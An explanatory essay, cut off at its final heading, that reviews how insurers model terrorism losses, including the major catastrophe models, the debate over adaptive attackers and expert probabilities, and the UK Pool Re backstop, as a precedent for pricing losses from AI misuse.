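# Terrorism catastrophe models as a guide to pricing losses from AI misuse

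## How insurers have modelled terrorism losses since 9/11

A terrorism catastrophe model is a computer program that simulates many thousands of attacks on a real list of insured buildings and people, and calculates what an insurer would owe after each one. Modelling firms released the first of these models in 2002. Insurers use later versions to set prices, to limit how much they insure in one district and to decide how much protection to buy for themselves. Earthquake and windstorm models are older, but terrorists, unlike natural hazards, choose when and where to strike. People who deliberately use AI systems to do harm make such choices too, so terrorism models are worth examining as a precedent for pricing losses from AI misuse.

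### Premiums and the parts of a catastrophe model

An insurer collects premiums from all its policyholders to pay for the losses of a few. It bases each premium on the expected loss, which is frequency (how often an event happens in an average year) multiplied by severity (how much the event costs), and adds expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty. For car accidents and house fires, actuaries can estimate both frequency and severity from past claims. Seaquist (2011) wrote in *Assessing Terrorism Risk Ten Years After 9/11*, an article for the modelling firm AIR Worldwide, that insurance markets function well when losses are frequent, small, uncorrelated and random. Catastrophes violate most of those conditions. Decades may pass without one, and then a single event triggers claims on many policies at once, which is known as accumulation risk. Insurers therefore buy their own insurance,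 called reinsurance, which usually pays the part of their losses above an agreed amount.

Insurers use catastrophe models to make up for the missing claims record. Each model contains an event set, a long list of possible events with a yearly rate for each. The model estimates what each event would do to the insured buildings and people within its reach, then applies the policy terms to convert damage into insured loss. For example, if a bomb does $30m of damage to an office block whose owner bears the first $5m and whose policy pays at most $20m, the insurer owes $20m. The software repeats this calculation for every policy and every event.

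A portfolio with only three possible events shows how the results come out. The figures are illustrative.

| Event | Yearly rate | Insured loss | Rate × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 (once in 50 years) | $1bn | $20m |
| B | 0.005 (once in 200 years) | $10bn | $50m |
| C | 0.0005 (once in 2,000 years) | $100bn | $50m |
| All | 0.0255 | | $120m |

The last column adds up to the average annual loss, $120m, and that is the figure on which an insurer builds the premium. To find the chance of a year with an event of $10bn or more, add the rates of B and C: about 0.55%. The same sum for $1bn or more gives about 2.5%, and for $100bn 0.05%. A graph of these chances against the loss amounts is an exceedance probability curve. (This version counts single events. Another version adds together all the losses of a year.)

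Hardly any year's loss is close to the average. The standard deviation of the yearly loss in this example is about $2.3bn, almost twenty times the mean. The corresponding ratio for US terrorism is almost six in *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk*, a white paper from around 2013 by RMS, another modelling firm. These ratios measure how much losses vary from year to year if the rates are right, and don't include uncertainty about the rates themselves.

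That doubt matters more for terrorism than for most perils. If every rate in the table were five times as high and the loss estimates stayed the same, the average annual loss, which forms the core of the premium, would also rise fivefold, to $600m. The chance of a year with a $10bn event would rise from 0.55% to about 2.7%.

### From unpriced cover to commercial models

Before 2001 American insurers included terrorism in most standard commercial policies "essentially free of charge", as Seaquist put it, because earlier attacks in the country had been small enough to treat as a cost of doing business. The 9/11 attacks then cost insurers about $35.6bn in 2005 dollars, according to *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models* (Mitchell and Silke, 2023). About $21bn of that was for property damage and business interruption, and the rest was for other lines such as workers' compensation.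 The next costliest attack on its list, a bomb near London's NatWest Tower, cost insurers $1bn. Some estimates for 9/11 are higher, partly because they use later dollars. Chia (2016), also writing for AIR, gave about $44bn in 2016 dollars. Reinsurers immediately cut back the cover they offered, and the insurers who still had to cover terrorism needed a way to measure their exposure.

AIR and RMS both had products on sale within about a year of 9/11. Insurance Journal reported the launch of RMS's U.S. Terrorism Risk model in September 2002, with roughly 1,500 targets and 16 modes of attack. Most of the literature calls it the RMS Probabilistic Terrorism Model. Mitchell and Silke say the model was released under that name in 2003, while RMS says it was developed in 2002. The 2002 date most likely refers to the first American product, and the 2003 date to its release under the later name.

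### Three routes to an attack rate

Mitchell and Silke compared the three models in common use by reading their makers' technical documents. Mitchell works for Guy Carpenter, the reinsurance broker that owns one of them, Sunstone, but the article criticises Sunstone's damage calculation more than either rival's. All three models combine a database of places that terrorists might attack, a matrix with a rate for each pairing of attack type and target type, and a damage footprint for each attack type. The software simulates every plausible attack at every suitable target and multiplies each resulting loss by its rate. The models differ in where the rates come from.

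RMS, now part of Moody's, starts by assuming that an attack has succeeded, then estimates how likely each scenario is relative to the others in the same country. This conditional probability combines the relative likelihoods of the attack mode, the city and the type of target. For conventional weapons, the attack mode likelihood depends on how often terrorists have used the weapon, how hard it is to use and how often the authorities stop plots that involve it, so smaller devices get more weight than large ones. There is nearly no record of attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, so for these RMS uses an event tree, which follows a plot through uncertain stages such as obtaining the material and escaping detection. RMS bases the city likelihood mainly on population, economic output and evidence that terrorists intend to attack there. It bases the target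 type likelihood on how often terrorists worldwide have attacked each type.

In an invented example, vehicle bombs account for half of all successful attacks, New York for 40% of those bombings, and office towers for 10% of the vehicle bombs in New York. If the model simply multiplies these shares, a successful attack has a 2% chance of being a vehicle bomb at a New York office tower. To get a yearly rate, RMS also needs to estimate how many successful attacks of any kind to expect in a year. If that number is 0.1, the scenario has a rate of 0.002, or once in 500 years. If it is 0.3, every scenario in the country becomes three times as frequent. RMS estimates this number by counting plots that ended in American court convictions, together with the few that the authorities missed. Gordon Woo, the mathematician who designed the model, also used game theory to represent how terrorists respond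 to security.

AIR, now part of Verisk, gets its rates from a panel of counterterrorism specialists who had careers in the FBI, the CIA and the Departments of Defense and Energy. *Perspectives on Terrorism Modelling* (Churney 2006) named five of them, including a retired executive assistant director of the FBI. AIR combines their opinions using the Delphi method, a form of expert elicitation (a structured way of getting probabilities from specialists when data are scarce). Each expert gives estimates separately, sees anonymous feedback on the others' answers, and can revise in a further round. The anonymity keeps senior or forceful members from swaying the rest.

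For each pairing of terrorist group type (Islamist, state-sponsored or domestic) and weapon type, the panel breaks a plot into steps and scores each step for the resources, skill and time it needs and for its chance of success. These scores give the chance that the attack succeeds if the group chooses it. The experts also judge which weapons, targets and cities each group would choose and whether it would strike several places at once. AIR then spreads the resulting threat over individual landmarks, with extra weight on famous "trophy" targets (Seaquist 2002, *New Developments in Modeling of Catastrophic Events*). AIR Worldwide's *The AIR Model for Terrorism* reports that the firm uses these rates to simulate 500,000 years containing more than a million attacks.

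Scoring a plot step by step helps experts make disciplined estimates, but it can also magnify small disagreements. If a plot has four independent steps, an expert who gives each step a 70% chance of success arrives at 24% for the whole plot, while one who gives each step 80% arrives at 41%. A ten-point difference on each step therefore makes the second expert's overall estimate about 70% higher than the first's.

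Sunstone relies more directly on the historical record. Its modellers take past attacks from the Global Terrorism Database, a public catalogue of incidents, and weight them by age: 0.65 for an attack within the last five years, 0.25 for one between five and ten years old, 0.08 up to twenty-five years and 0.02 beyond that. Mitchell and Silke give the example of a region with two small bombings of police stations, one in 2018 and one in 1990. The raw frequency is 0.65 + 0.02 = 0.67. That figure determines the share of the region's total attack rate assigned to small bombings of police stations. The total rate is based on the number of attacks in the year before the model's release. An analyst may then raise or lower the rate for each pairing of weapon and target by up to 20%.

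The procedure is transparent, but once the 2018 bombing is more than five years old, the raw frequency falls by more than half, to 0.27, even though the same two attacks are counted. Mitchell and Silke call Sunstone's approach to probability "simplistic and somewhat arbitrary". Their more serious objection is that it makes no quantitative allowance for how good a country's police are at stopping attacks.

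Most of the comparison below follows Mitchell and Silke. The last row brings it up to date.

| | RMS (Moody's) | AIR (Verisk) | Sunstone (Guy Carpenter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of attack rates | Conditional probabilities from past attacks and plots | Delphi panel | Past attacks weighted by age |
| Targets | About 7,000 | About 300,000 | About 1.3 million |
| Reach of the probabilistic model | Large cities in seven countries | United States | Worldwide, with gaps |
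| Smallest bomb | 272 kg | 226 kg | Under 25 kg |
| Shootings | No | No | Yes |
| Damage depends on type of building | Yes | Yes | No |
| Current form | Terrorism HD: about 10,000 targets in 18 countries | Verisk Terrorism Model, still probabilistic only for the US | 1.5 million targets, more than 40 attack types |

The makers have updated their models since the documents that Mitchell and Silke read, which date from 2012 for RMS and 2014 for Sunstone. Moody's released Terrorism HD for property insurance in 2022. According to Winnan's *Introducing terrorism HD modeling on the Moody's RMS Intelligent Risk Platform*, it simulates more than two million events and explicitly represents coordinated attacks on several targets, which the older model approximated mathematically. The latest Sunstone figures are in the *Briefing* (2026) from Guy Carpenter, a broker that now trades as Marsh Re. Mitchell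 and Silke's judgement that the basic method has hardly changed since the models first appeared still seems right.

The number of targets in a model is a poor guide to its quality. Chia reported that AIR used only about 41,000 of its 300,000 landmarks in the simulated catalogue. RMS and AIR deliberately model the large attacks that could ruin an insurer, whereas Sunstone also includes the small, common ones whose losses add up across a portfolio. Two insurers with identical policies could therefore arrive at different prices if they bought different models. Mitchell and Silke propose running all three models on one standard portfolio to see how much their results differ, and list this as future work.

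### Engineering for severity, judgement for frequency

In 2006 the American Academy of Actuaries, the US profession's public policy body, used AIR's model to estimate what three attacks on New York would cost insurers, and reported the results to a presidential working group. The estimates were $12bn for a truck bomb, $447bn for a medium-sized chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack and $778bn for a large one (American Academy of Actuaries, 2006). According to Churney's slides, the medium attack was chemical and the large one biological. The American property and casualty industry then had a surplus, the capital available to absorb unexpected losses, of $414bn. Workers' compensation, from which insurers could not exclude terrorism, accounted for $484bn of the estimated loss from the large attack.

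None of those numbers contains a probability. They depend on blast physics, structural engineering and models of how toxic clouds drift, fields in which armed forces have invested for decades. Churney called weapons effects modelling "a mature engineering discipline". Outsiders can compare much of this modelling with real explosions. Lai (2022), writing for Verisk, reported that the model's blast pressures closely matched those of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, and that it reproduced the reported costs of that attack and of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. The model also performed well on an explosion the size of the one in Beirut's port in 2020, which was far larger than that of any conventional weapon it includes.

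The engineering in these models is less reassuring for the most extreme losses, because the modellers have to choose the size of the weapon. RMS put the loss from an anthrax attack on Philadelphia at $44bn with one kilogram of slurry and at $216bn with 75 kilograms. AIR's anthrax scenarios stop at one kilogram. Mitchell and Silke found it hard to justify the sizes any of the three firms chose.

Modellers have no equivalent of blast physics for estimating how often attacks will occur. The Academy described attack probabilities as "somewhat judgmental and a key source of uncertainty", and the history of revisions supports that description. In 2011 AIR cut its estimates for the United States after its experts reassessed the threat. Claims Journal quoted Seaquist as explaining that al-Qaeda and its allies had lost capability for large coordinated attacks and were turning to weapons that need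 less training. By 2016, as Islamic State gained strength, AIR had raised its estimate of the likely frequency of attacks, Chia reported. RMS cut the frequency of large attacks in Britain and four other countries, according to its *Managing the Changing Landscape of Terrorism Risk* (2014). Four years later RMS (2018) left overall frequency unchanged in six countries, including the United States, but shifted likelihood from bombs to armed attacks. Each revision may have been sensible, but all of them changed modelled losses for reasons unrelated to the damage a given bomb does to a given building.

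These judgements affect ordinary policyholders. AIR's parent company, the Insurance Services Office, based its advisory loss costs for terrorism on AIR's average annual losses, and insurers in most states used them as a starting point for premiums. The modellers acknowledge that the attack frequencies are uncertain. Insurance Journal (2004) reported that RMS was offering customers a choice of "Risk Outlooks", some more and some less threatening than the consensus view, and Lai lists adjustable attack frequency among the Verisk model's features. These settings let an insurer see how much its results depend on the assumed frequency, but they do not help it choose the right one.

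The Academy had more faith in the models' relative estimates. It considered their ranking of places by risk credible enough for insurers to manage their portfolios, even where the absolute level of risk was in doubt. An insurer can use a ranking to decide whether to take on another tower in Manhattan or one in Denver, but it needs the absolute level to set a price for either.

### Why few losses can test the models

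A hurricane modeller can compare predicted frequencies with hundreds of recorded storms, and a tornado modeller with thousands. The Academy pointed out that there was only one observation of catastrophic terrorism in the United States. If the rate is constant and one event occurred in fifty years, the usual 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about once in nine years to about once in 2,000 years. Estimates of average annual loss based on the two ends of that range differ by a factor of about 220, and both are consistent with the record.

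Both big modelling firms have nonetheless offered evidence that their frequencies are sound. Seaquist argued in 2011 that ten years of experience agreed well with the panel's relative frequencies for weapons, targets and locations, citing an analysis of 32 plots against the United States. This is better evidence for the mix of attacks than for their number. It is imperfect even for the mix, since about 30% of the plots involved small arms and AIR leaves shootings out of its model because they seldom do much damage to property.

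RMS tested its model's attack frequency against the plots of the decade after 9/11, about thirty of which had led to convictions. Its analysts estimated how many of the plots would have succeeded, given the chances of interdiction (the authorities stopping a plot beforehand) and of technical failure. The result was close to the model's frequency. The check has some value, but the test and the model both assume that the chance of interdiction grows with the number of plotters. The test also includes hardly any losses. By RMS's count, only three major plotters in the United States got past the authorities between 9/11 and the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, and all three of their bombs failed.

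Foiled plots are the largest gap in the record. Mitchell and Silke note that incident databases mostly hold attacks that succeeded to some degree, and that nobody without security clearance in every country can tell how many others the police stopped. If terrorists launched two plots in one country and the police stopped one, and launched twenty in another and the police stopped nineteen, the database would show one attack in each. If policing in both then slipped so that it stopped only half of all plots, the same number of plots could be expected to produce one attack in the first country and ten in the second. AIR's panel makes some allowance for foiled plots and RMS uses convictions as a proxy, but governments keep the fuller evidence classified.

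Mitchell and Silke found no great demand among insurers for an overhaul of the models. They suspect the market treats them as good enough partly because few people in it understand the peril well, and partly because there have been too few large losses since 9/11 to expose a bad estimate.

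## Why an adaptive attacker upsets estimates of attack frequency

Insurers have few terrorism losses to learn from. Even a long record might mislead them, because terrorism is an adversarial peril, meaning that the people who cause the losses intend harm and change their plans in response to defences.

Woo pointed out in *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment* (2002) that an earthquake doesn't seek out the weakest building in a region, whereas terrorists with several prize targets to choose from may well pick the most vulnerable. Strengthening one building against earthquakes leaves the building next door no worse off, but posting guards at one building may send attackers next door. This is displacement, an attacker's shift to another target, method or time because someone has protected the first choice.

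*Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk* (Major, 2002) identified human intelligence and intent as the features that set terrorism apart from other catastrophe risks. Intent makes attack frequency hard to estimate because insurers have few attacks to learn from. Burglars adapt too, avoiding houses with alarms and learning to defeat new locks, but insurers receive burglary claims every day. Their figures therefore already include the effects of adaptation, and any new method will appear in the claims within months. Catastrophic terrorist attacks are so rare that the groups, their weapons and the defences may all have changed from one to the next.

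The case against ordinary frequency estimates runs as follows:

1. Attackers choose their targets, weapons and timing.
2. They learn before they choose. They scout targets, watch the defences and may read published rankings of risk.
3. The probability of each attack therefore depends on what the attackers know when they decide, and the defender may not know it.
4. So a rate taken from past attacks or from the defender's experts may be wrong, even if the experts are well calibrated, meaning that events to which they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

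### What an attacker can learn

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, tested this reasoning with small invented examples. They criticized the use of probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers developed for systems such as nuclear reactors, which links the probabilities of events and their consequences. For terrorism, the method usually multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the harm if it does.

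Suppose that experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and that the attacker knows the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work, so he carries out the third. His knowledge of the ranking has made it wrong, since the top two attacks now have no chance of happening. A less confident attacker might instead trust the defender's analysis and attempt the attack rated most likely to succeed. The ranking would then prove correct because he followed it, and the experts could have done just as well by drawing lots. They might have produced the same ranking in both cases, so the true risk depends on the attacker's decision rule, which the formula omits.

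Both stories work only if the attacker has seen the defender's analysis, and insurers don't publish their full models. Brown and Cox's main example holds even if the attacker hasn't seen the analysis.

An attacker has the resources for only one of two plans, each against a different target. Both sides know that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B 60%. A successful attack on an unprotected target kills a million people. The defender can guard one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or guard both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either. The attacker cares only about success, so he should choose plan B, and the defender should guard that plan's target heavily.

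If the attacker instead finds out in advance whether B will work, there is a 60% chance that he learns it will and attacks B. Otherwise he attacks A, which still has a 30% chance of working. Guarding only B saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while splitting the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The defender who guards only B has both probabilities right but wrongly assumes that the attacker will decide using the information both sides have today.

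If the attacker can investigate both plans, and prefers A when both would work, he attacks A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Otherwise he learns that neither will work and gives up. The probability of an attack on A is therefore 0, 0.4 or 0.3, depending on research that the defender can't observe. Brown and Cox use the term "uncertainty set" for all the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows. They advise against picking one member of the set as a best guess. A robust choice is the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss across the set.

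Their figures give these expected deaths:

| What the attacker can learn first | Chance of attack on A / on B | Guard B only | Guard both lightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0 / 1 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 0.4 / 0.6 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will work | 0.3 / 0.42 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Guarding only A is worse than either of the other options in every row. The robust defender splits the defence and accepts 60,000 more expected deaths if the attacker has learned nothing.

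Insurers pay mainly for attacks that succeed, and the chance of a successful attack is higher in the last row (72%) than when the attacker has to guess (60%). Brown and Cox describe the last row as the lowest risk for the defender, because a well-informed attacker sometimes abandons the attempt. Attempts are less likely in that row, but all of them succeed.

Records of past attacks can mislead in a similar way. In another of their invented examples, 46% of 1,100 type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of 1,011 type B attacks. A defender with money to improve one defence would naturally spend it on A. What the defender doesn't know is that some of the attackers are elite and the rest ordinary:

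| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is easier for both groups, but the defender in the example has only the totals in the bottom row. B looks harder there only because nearly all the people who tried it were ordinary attackers. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. If stronger defences against A moved everyone to B, and each group's success rate held, the overall rate would rise from 29% to about 49%. The 91% elite success rate for B comes from only eleven attacks, so it is unreliable, but the reversal doesn't require a rate that high.

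### The dispute over expert probabilities

This argument began over the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 disease agents by risk. Dozens of experts supplied probabilities for each stage of a plot, such as choosing a target, choosing a pathogen and trying to obtain it. DHS then asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the work.

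The National Research Council's review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), reported mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted results, and models far more detailed than the data could support. According to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a summary of the findings by Parnell, Borio, Brown and two other members of the review committee, the experts had assigned probabilities to terrorists' decisions just as they would to an earthquake or a reactor failure. The committee unanimously judged the assessment unsuitable for risk management.

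It proposed three alternatives, all of which calculate the attackers' best choices instead of asking experts how likely each choice is. The first treats both sides' actions as decisions and leaves only matters such as the spread of disease to chance. The second has three stages: the defender invests where the attacker can see it, the attacker responds, and the defender uses those investments to deal with the attack. The third is a game-theoretic model with randomly varying consequences. All three still require judgement, because an analyst has to specify what the terrorists want and what they know.

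In the commentary's weakest argument, Parnell and colleagues suggest that before 9/11 experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to its using airliners, multiplied them, and dismissed the result as negligible. Any single scenario looks negligible if an analyst divides a threat finely enough, but dividing the threat doesn't reduce the total probability across all the scenarios. A more serious danger is that analysts leave a scenario out.

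DHS promised to use the review's "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later editions, but it also had objections. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues made the fuller case for expert probabilities in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that a probability is always a statement of belief given current knowledge, so an analyst can estimate the chance of each attack given today's defences and intelligence about terrorists, then estimate it again when the defences change. They saw "no fundamental difference" between this and estimating the probability of a natural hazard.

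Ezell and colleagues also argued that the realistic alternative to numbers is often vague language. In 1951 American intelligence officers wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". When one of them asked his co-authors what odds they had meant, the answers ranged from 80–20 in favour to 80–20 against. Ezell and colleagues did acknowledge that it is nearly impossible to tell whether an adversary has noticed a new defence and changed plans because of it.

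Brown and Cox wrote their examples in response to this article. After Ezell objected that toy examples don't show how their own methods would work at full scale, Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't base an estimate on knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that expert forecasts of political events tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. They were also unimpressed by the 80% accuracy target of a US military system for predicting international crises. An evaluation of that system had found that a naive model could come close to 80%, largely by projecting each country's recent past forward, but would miss every new outbreak of conflict.

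Brown and Cox are right about the logic. Their examples show that the usual formula can recommend the wrong defence even when every number in it is sound. They don't show how often that happens or how much loss it causes in practice. They also don't rule out using probabilities, since a defender who knew that the attacker could investigate plan B would correctly put the chance of an attack on A at 40%. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, but complain that they usually don't. Insua, Banks (who had sat on the 2008 committee) and colleagues took up that task in *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling* (2021). They break the forecast of an opponent's action into several simpler judgements, get those from experts, and combine them.

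### Woo's case for modelling adaptation

Gordon Woo, who designed the RMS model, agrees that terrorists adapt but thinks they do so in regular ways. He argues that they choose the weapons and targets with the fewest barriers to success. In a 2020 article for RMS, he gave the London bombings of July 2005 as an example. The four bombers attacked trains and a bus, which had minimal security, rather than a well-defended government building. Woo's original mathematics already allowed for this displacement, using game theory to move some of the probability away from the most attractive targets because those are likely to have the best protection.

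Woo also argues that in countries with competent security services, those services largely determine how many plots succeed, however often terrorists plot. In September 2013 he told a committee of the U.S. House that American terrorism cover was "essentially insurance against the failure of counterterrorism".

His 2002 paper gives a simple model of how this affects the frequency of macroterrorism, his term for attacks that cause more than $1bn of loss or 500 deaths. In the model, security is either relaxed or strict, and in the simplest version major attacks succeed only while it is relaxed, at a rate of U a year. Each success makes security strict, and strict security relaxes again at a rate of V a year, as budgets shrink and public fear fades.

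Relaxed security lasts 1/U years on average before an attack, and strict security then lasts 1/V years on average before it lapses. One attack therefore occurs per cycle of 1/U + 1/V years, a long-run frequency of UV/(U+V) per year. If U is 0.5 and V is 0.25, the cycle takes 2 + 4 = 6 years. If the authorities keep security strict for twice as long, V falls to 0.125 and the cycle takes 2 + 8 = 10 years.

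Greater effort by the terrorists would shorten the interval only modestly. If they doubled U to 1 and V stayed at 0.25, the interval would fall from six years to five, and no increase in U could bring it below four. The result assumes that strict security stops every major attack, and Woo offered the model as a teaching illustration.

In this model, the attack rate also varies over time, whereas a simple catastrophe model would assume it is constant. With the original figures, a year that begins under relaxed security has a 39% chance of at least one major attack, compared with 5% for a year that begins just after an attack. An insurer selling one-year policies would need to know which state the country was in and charge about eight times as much under relaxed security, even though the long-run frequency is the same. By this logic, the safest time to sell cover is just after an attack, which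 is when reinsurers cut back in 2001.

Woo separately argues that larger plots are more likely to be discovered, or "too many terrorists spoil the plot". Each member may give the plot away through a phone call, a purchase or a talkative friend. In his 2013 slides, *Comparative Risk Assessment of Terrorism and Natural Hazards*, he put the chance that the authorities stop a plot at 26% for one plotter, 60% for three and 95% for ten. These figures are roughly what results if each plotter has an independent 26% chance of giving the plot away.

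If that is right, surveillance makes the largest losses rarer, since ambitious attacks usually need more people. It also gives terrorists a reason to work alone, and Woo notes that individuals carried out most of the successful attacks in Britain after 2005. The independence assumption is doubtful for close relatives, such as the two brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon. The percentages also hold only where the security services are good. In Pakistan, Woo said, most plots went ahead.

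Woo's reasoning works for groups such as al-Qaeda and Islamic State because they have few resources compared with the agencies hunting them. State sponsors can supply money, training and weapons that such groups could not get by themselves, and Woo accepts that state-sponsored terrorism is much harder to model, especially when it involves nuclear or chemical weapons. In those cases he relies on expert judgement instead.

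### Pricing a portfolio or choosing what to defend

At the same House hearing, Eric Smith, who ran the reinsurer Swiss Re's American business, told the committee that "terrorism risk can't be modelled". Both witnesses had an interest in the answer, since Smith was asking Congress to renew the federal backstop and Woo's employer sold terrorism models. Woo has sometimes overstated his case too. In the 2020 article, he wrote that his firm's model relies on subjective opinion no more than models of natural hazards do, which is hard to reconcile with how little data there is on major attacks.

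Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different decisions in mind. Woo did not claim to predict the next attack. He compared himself to a seismologist, who can't say when California's next great earthquake will come but can estimate a portfolio's chance of loss. He also contrasted insurers, who need to know the risk over a period of months, with authorities, who want warnings and priorities for urgent defence. Brown and Cox were writing for the authorities.

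In their two-plan example, suppose an insurer covers both targets equally and there are no defences. The chance of a successful attack is 60% if the attacker learns nothing beforehand, and 72% if he can investigate B or both plans. An insurer that ignored the attacker's research would underprice its cover by a sixth, which an ordinary safety margin might absorb. The same oversight would lead the defender to guard the wrong place. The error would also be much more serious for an insurer that covered only target A, which would calculate no chance of a loss when the actual chance was 12% or 30%.

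Displacement is therefore a smaller problem for an insurer whose policies cover many likely targets than for one with most of its business in a few streets of Manhattan. But the example assumes exactly one attacker, ready to strike, whereas an insurer has to estimate how many attackers there will be. To use Woo's formula, it needs values for U and V, which are hard to infer from a long quiet period because the quiet could mean that terrorists are weak, that security has stayed tight or that the country has been lucky. Spreading policies across the country doesn't protect an insurer from a mistake about V, because if national counterterrorism weakens, the risk rises in every city at once.

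## Public backstops for terrorism insurance in the United States and Britain

An insurer can't protect itself against misjudging national counterterrorism by spreading its risk across many policies, but it can refuse to cover terrorism. Most British insurers did so after the Provisional IRA bombed the City of London in 1992, and American insurers generally did the same after 9/11. Each government responded with a backstop, a promise to pay part of insured losses above a set level.

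A public backstop suits risks whose severity insurers can estimate better than their frequency. A private reinsurer has to collect enough premium before a loss, so it needs a rough idea of how often losses will occur. A government can borrow after an attack and recover the cost over the following years, so it can base the amount it collects on the actual loss. The government also has evidence on foiled plots that insurers lack.

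### How cover disappeared twice

In April 1992 an IRA bomb wrecked the Baltic Exchange in London's financial district. Tom Clementi, who now runs the British terrorism reinsurer Pool Re, recalled in City AM's *Pool Re* that private insurers withdrew because losses were "coming thick and fast". These insurers had plenty of recent claims, but couldn't use them to predict when the campaign would end or how large the next bomb would be. The NatWest Tower bomb followed in April 1993. By then John Major's government had decided it couldn't leave businesses without cover, and it set up Pool Re with the insurance industry that year.

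In the United States, a single day's losses had the same effect. Webel (2025), a specialist at Congress's research service, testified in *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* that terrorism cover became difficult to find at nearly any price. Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026) reports that construction projects stalled because lenders would not finance a building without the insurance. The economy was already weak, so it is hard to say how much construction the lack of cover prevented. Lenders are still concerned about losing cover. In a letter printed in the Congressional Record (2026), the Mortgage Bankers Association put outstanding commercial property mortgages at $5.02tn and warned that a gap in terrorism cover would make buildings harder to finance, sell and buy.

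### Pool Re

Pool Re is a mutual, owned by the insurers who use it. Any insurer authorised in the UK may join, and nearly all the country's property insurers have. They account for about 90% of the commercial terrorism market, according to Clementi (2024), in *Fallbeispiel Pool Re (UK)*, a set of slides for a Swiss insurance conference. A member that insures a commercial property must offer terrorism cover if the customer asks. Pool Re's *Annual Report 2022-23* (2023) states that members can accept such business however many of their other customers are in the same street. This addresses accumulation risk, which would lead a cautious private insurer to turn some of those customers away.

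Businesses pay premiums to the member insurers, who pay Pool Re for reinsurance. After an attack that the Treasury has certified as terrorism, each member bears its own losses up to a fixed threshold, called its retention, and claims the rest from Pool Re. The layers below, from Pool Re's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026), show who pays as the total loss grows.

| Layer, starting with the first losses | Amount | Running total |
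|---|---|---|
| Members' retentions | £0.45bn | £0.45bn |
| Pool Re's investment fund, first part | £0.45bn | £0.90bn |
| Catastrophe bond | £0.10bn | £1.00bn |
| Private reinsurance | £2.75bn | £3.75bn |
| Pool Re's investment fund, second part | £6.99bn | £10.74bn |
| Money held by the Treasury to Pool Re's credit | £2.37bn | £13.11bn |
| Treasury loan | Unlimited | |

If an attack cost £5bn, members would pay £0.45bn, private reinsurers and bond investors £2.85bn, and Pool Re's own fund the remaining £1.7bn. A £20bn attack would use up every layer and require a Treasury loan of about £6.9bn.

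Artemis, a trade publication on catastrophe bonds, reported that the private reinsurance comes from 65 international companies. Investors in a catastrophe bond put up cash and earn interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Pool Re issued another £100m of these bonds in March 2026, bringing the total to £200m, a record for a terrorism series according to Intelligent Insurer's *Pool Re completes £100m catastrophe bond to boost UK terrorism resilience* (2026). Some private investors are therefore willing to bet on how often terrorists succeed, but so far only with sums that are tiny compared with the rest of the structure.

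Pool Re pays the Treasury for its promise of a loan, whether or not Pool Re ever borrows. *Government guaranteed insurance against systemic risk*, an analysis by Britain's official fiscal forecaster, the OBR, put the price at about half of Pool Re's premiums and a quarter of its investment returns, though these figures are several years old. Those payments built up the credit at the Treasury that forms the last layer before the loan. Setting the price as a share of premiums avoids the need to estimate how often the Treasury will have to lend.

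Pool Re would repay any loan from future premiums, so it says the arrangement costs taxpayers nothing in the long run. That is true only if businesses keep buying enough cover after a catastrophe to pay off the debt, which has not been tested. Since 1993 Pool Re has paid £634m in claims for more than a dozen attacks, or about £1.25bn after adjusting for inflation, without ever needing the guarantee.

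The latest reform followed a Treasury review that began in September 2020. HM Treasury's *Review of Pool Re* found the pool still essential to most of the market, although some businesses now buy terrorism cover elsewhere. The government considered limiting its guarantee, but Pool Re's *Member Consultation Document* (2022) reports that the company persuaded it not to by arguing that any cap would make insurers less able to offer cover. Instead, members agreed to move to treaty reinsurance, in which one contract covers a member's whole portfolio, and to change their retentions so that private insurers would carry more of the risk.

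According to HM Treasury's *Pool Re to offer cheaper premiums and unlimited guarantee extended*, the reform cut overall prices by 20%, extended the guarantee for five years and allowed prices to reflect location in more detail. The more detailed location pricing relies on ranking places by risk, which the American Academy of Actuaries thought the models did best. The 20% cut was instead meant to get more businesses to buy cover, and a scheme backed by an unlimited loan can lower prices for that reason without first determining how likely an attack is.

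### The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act

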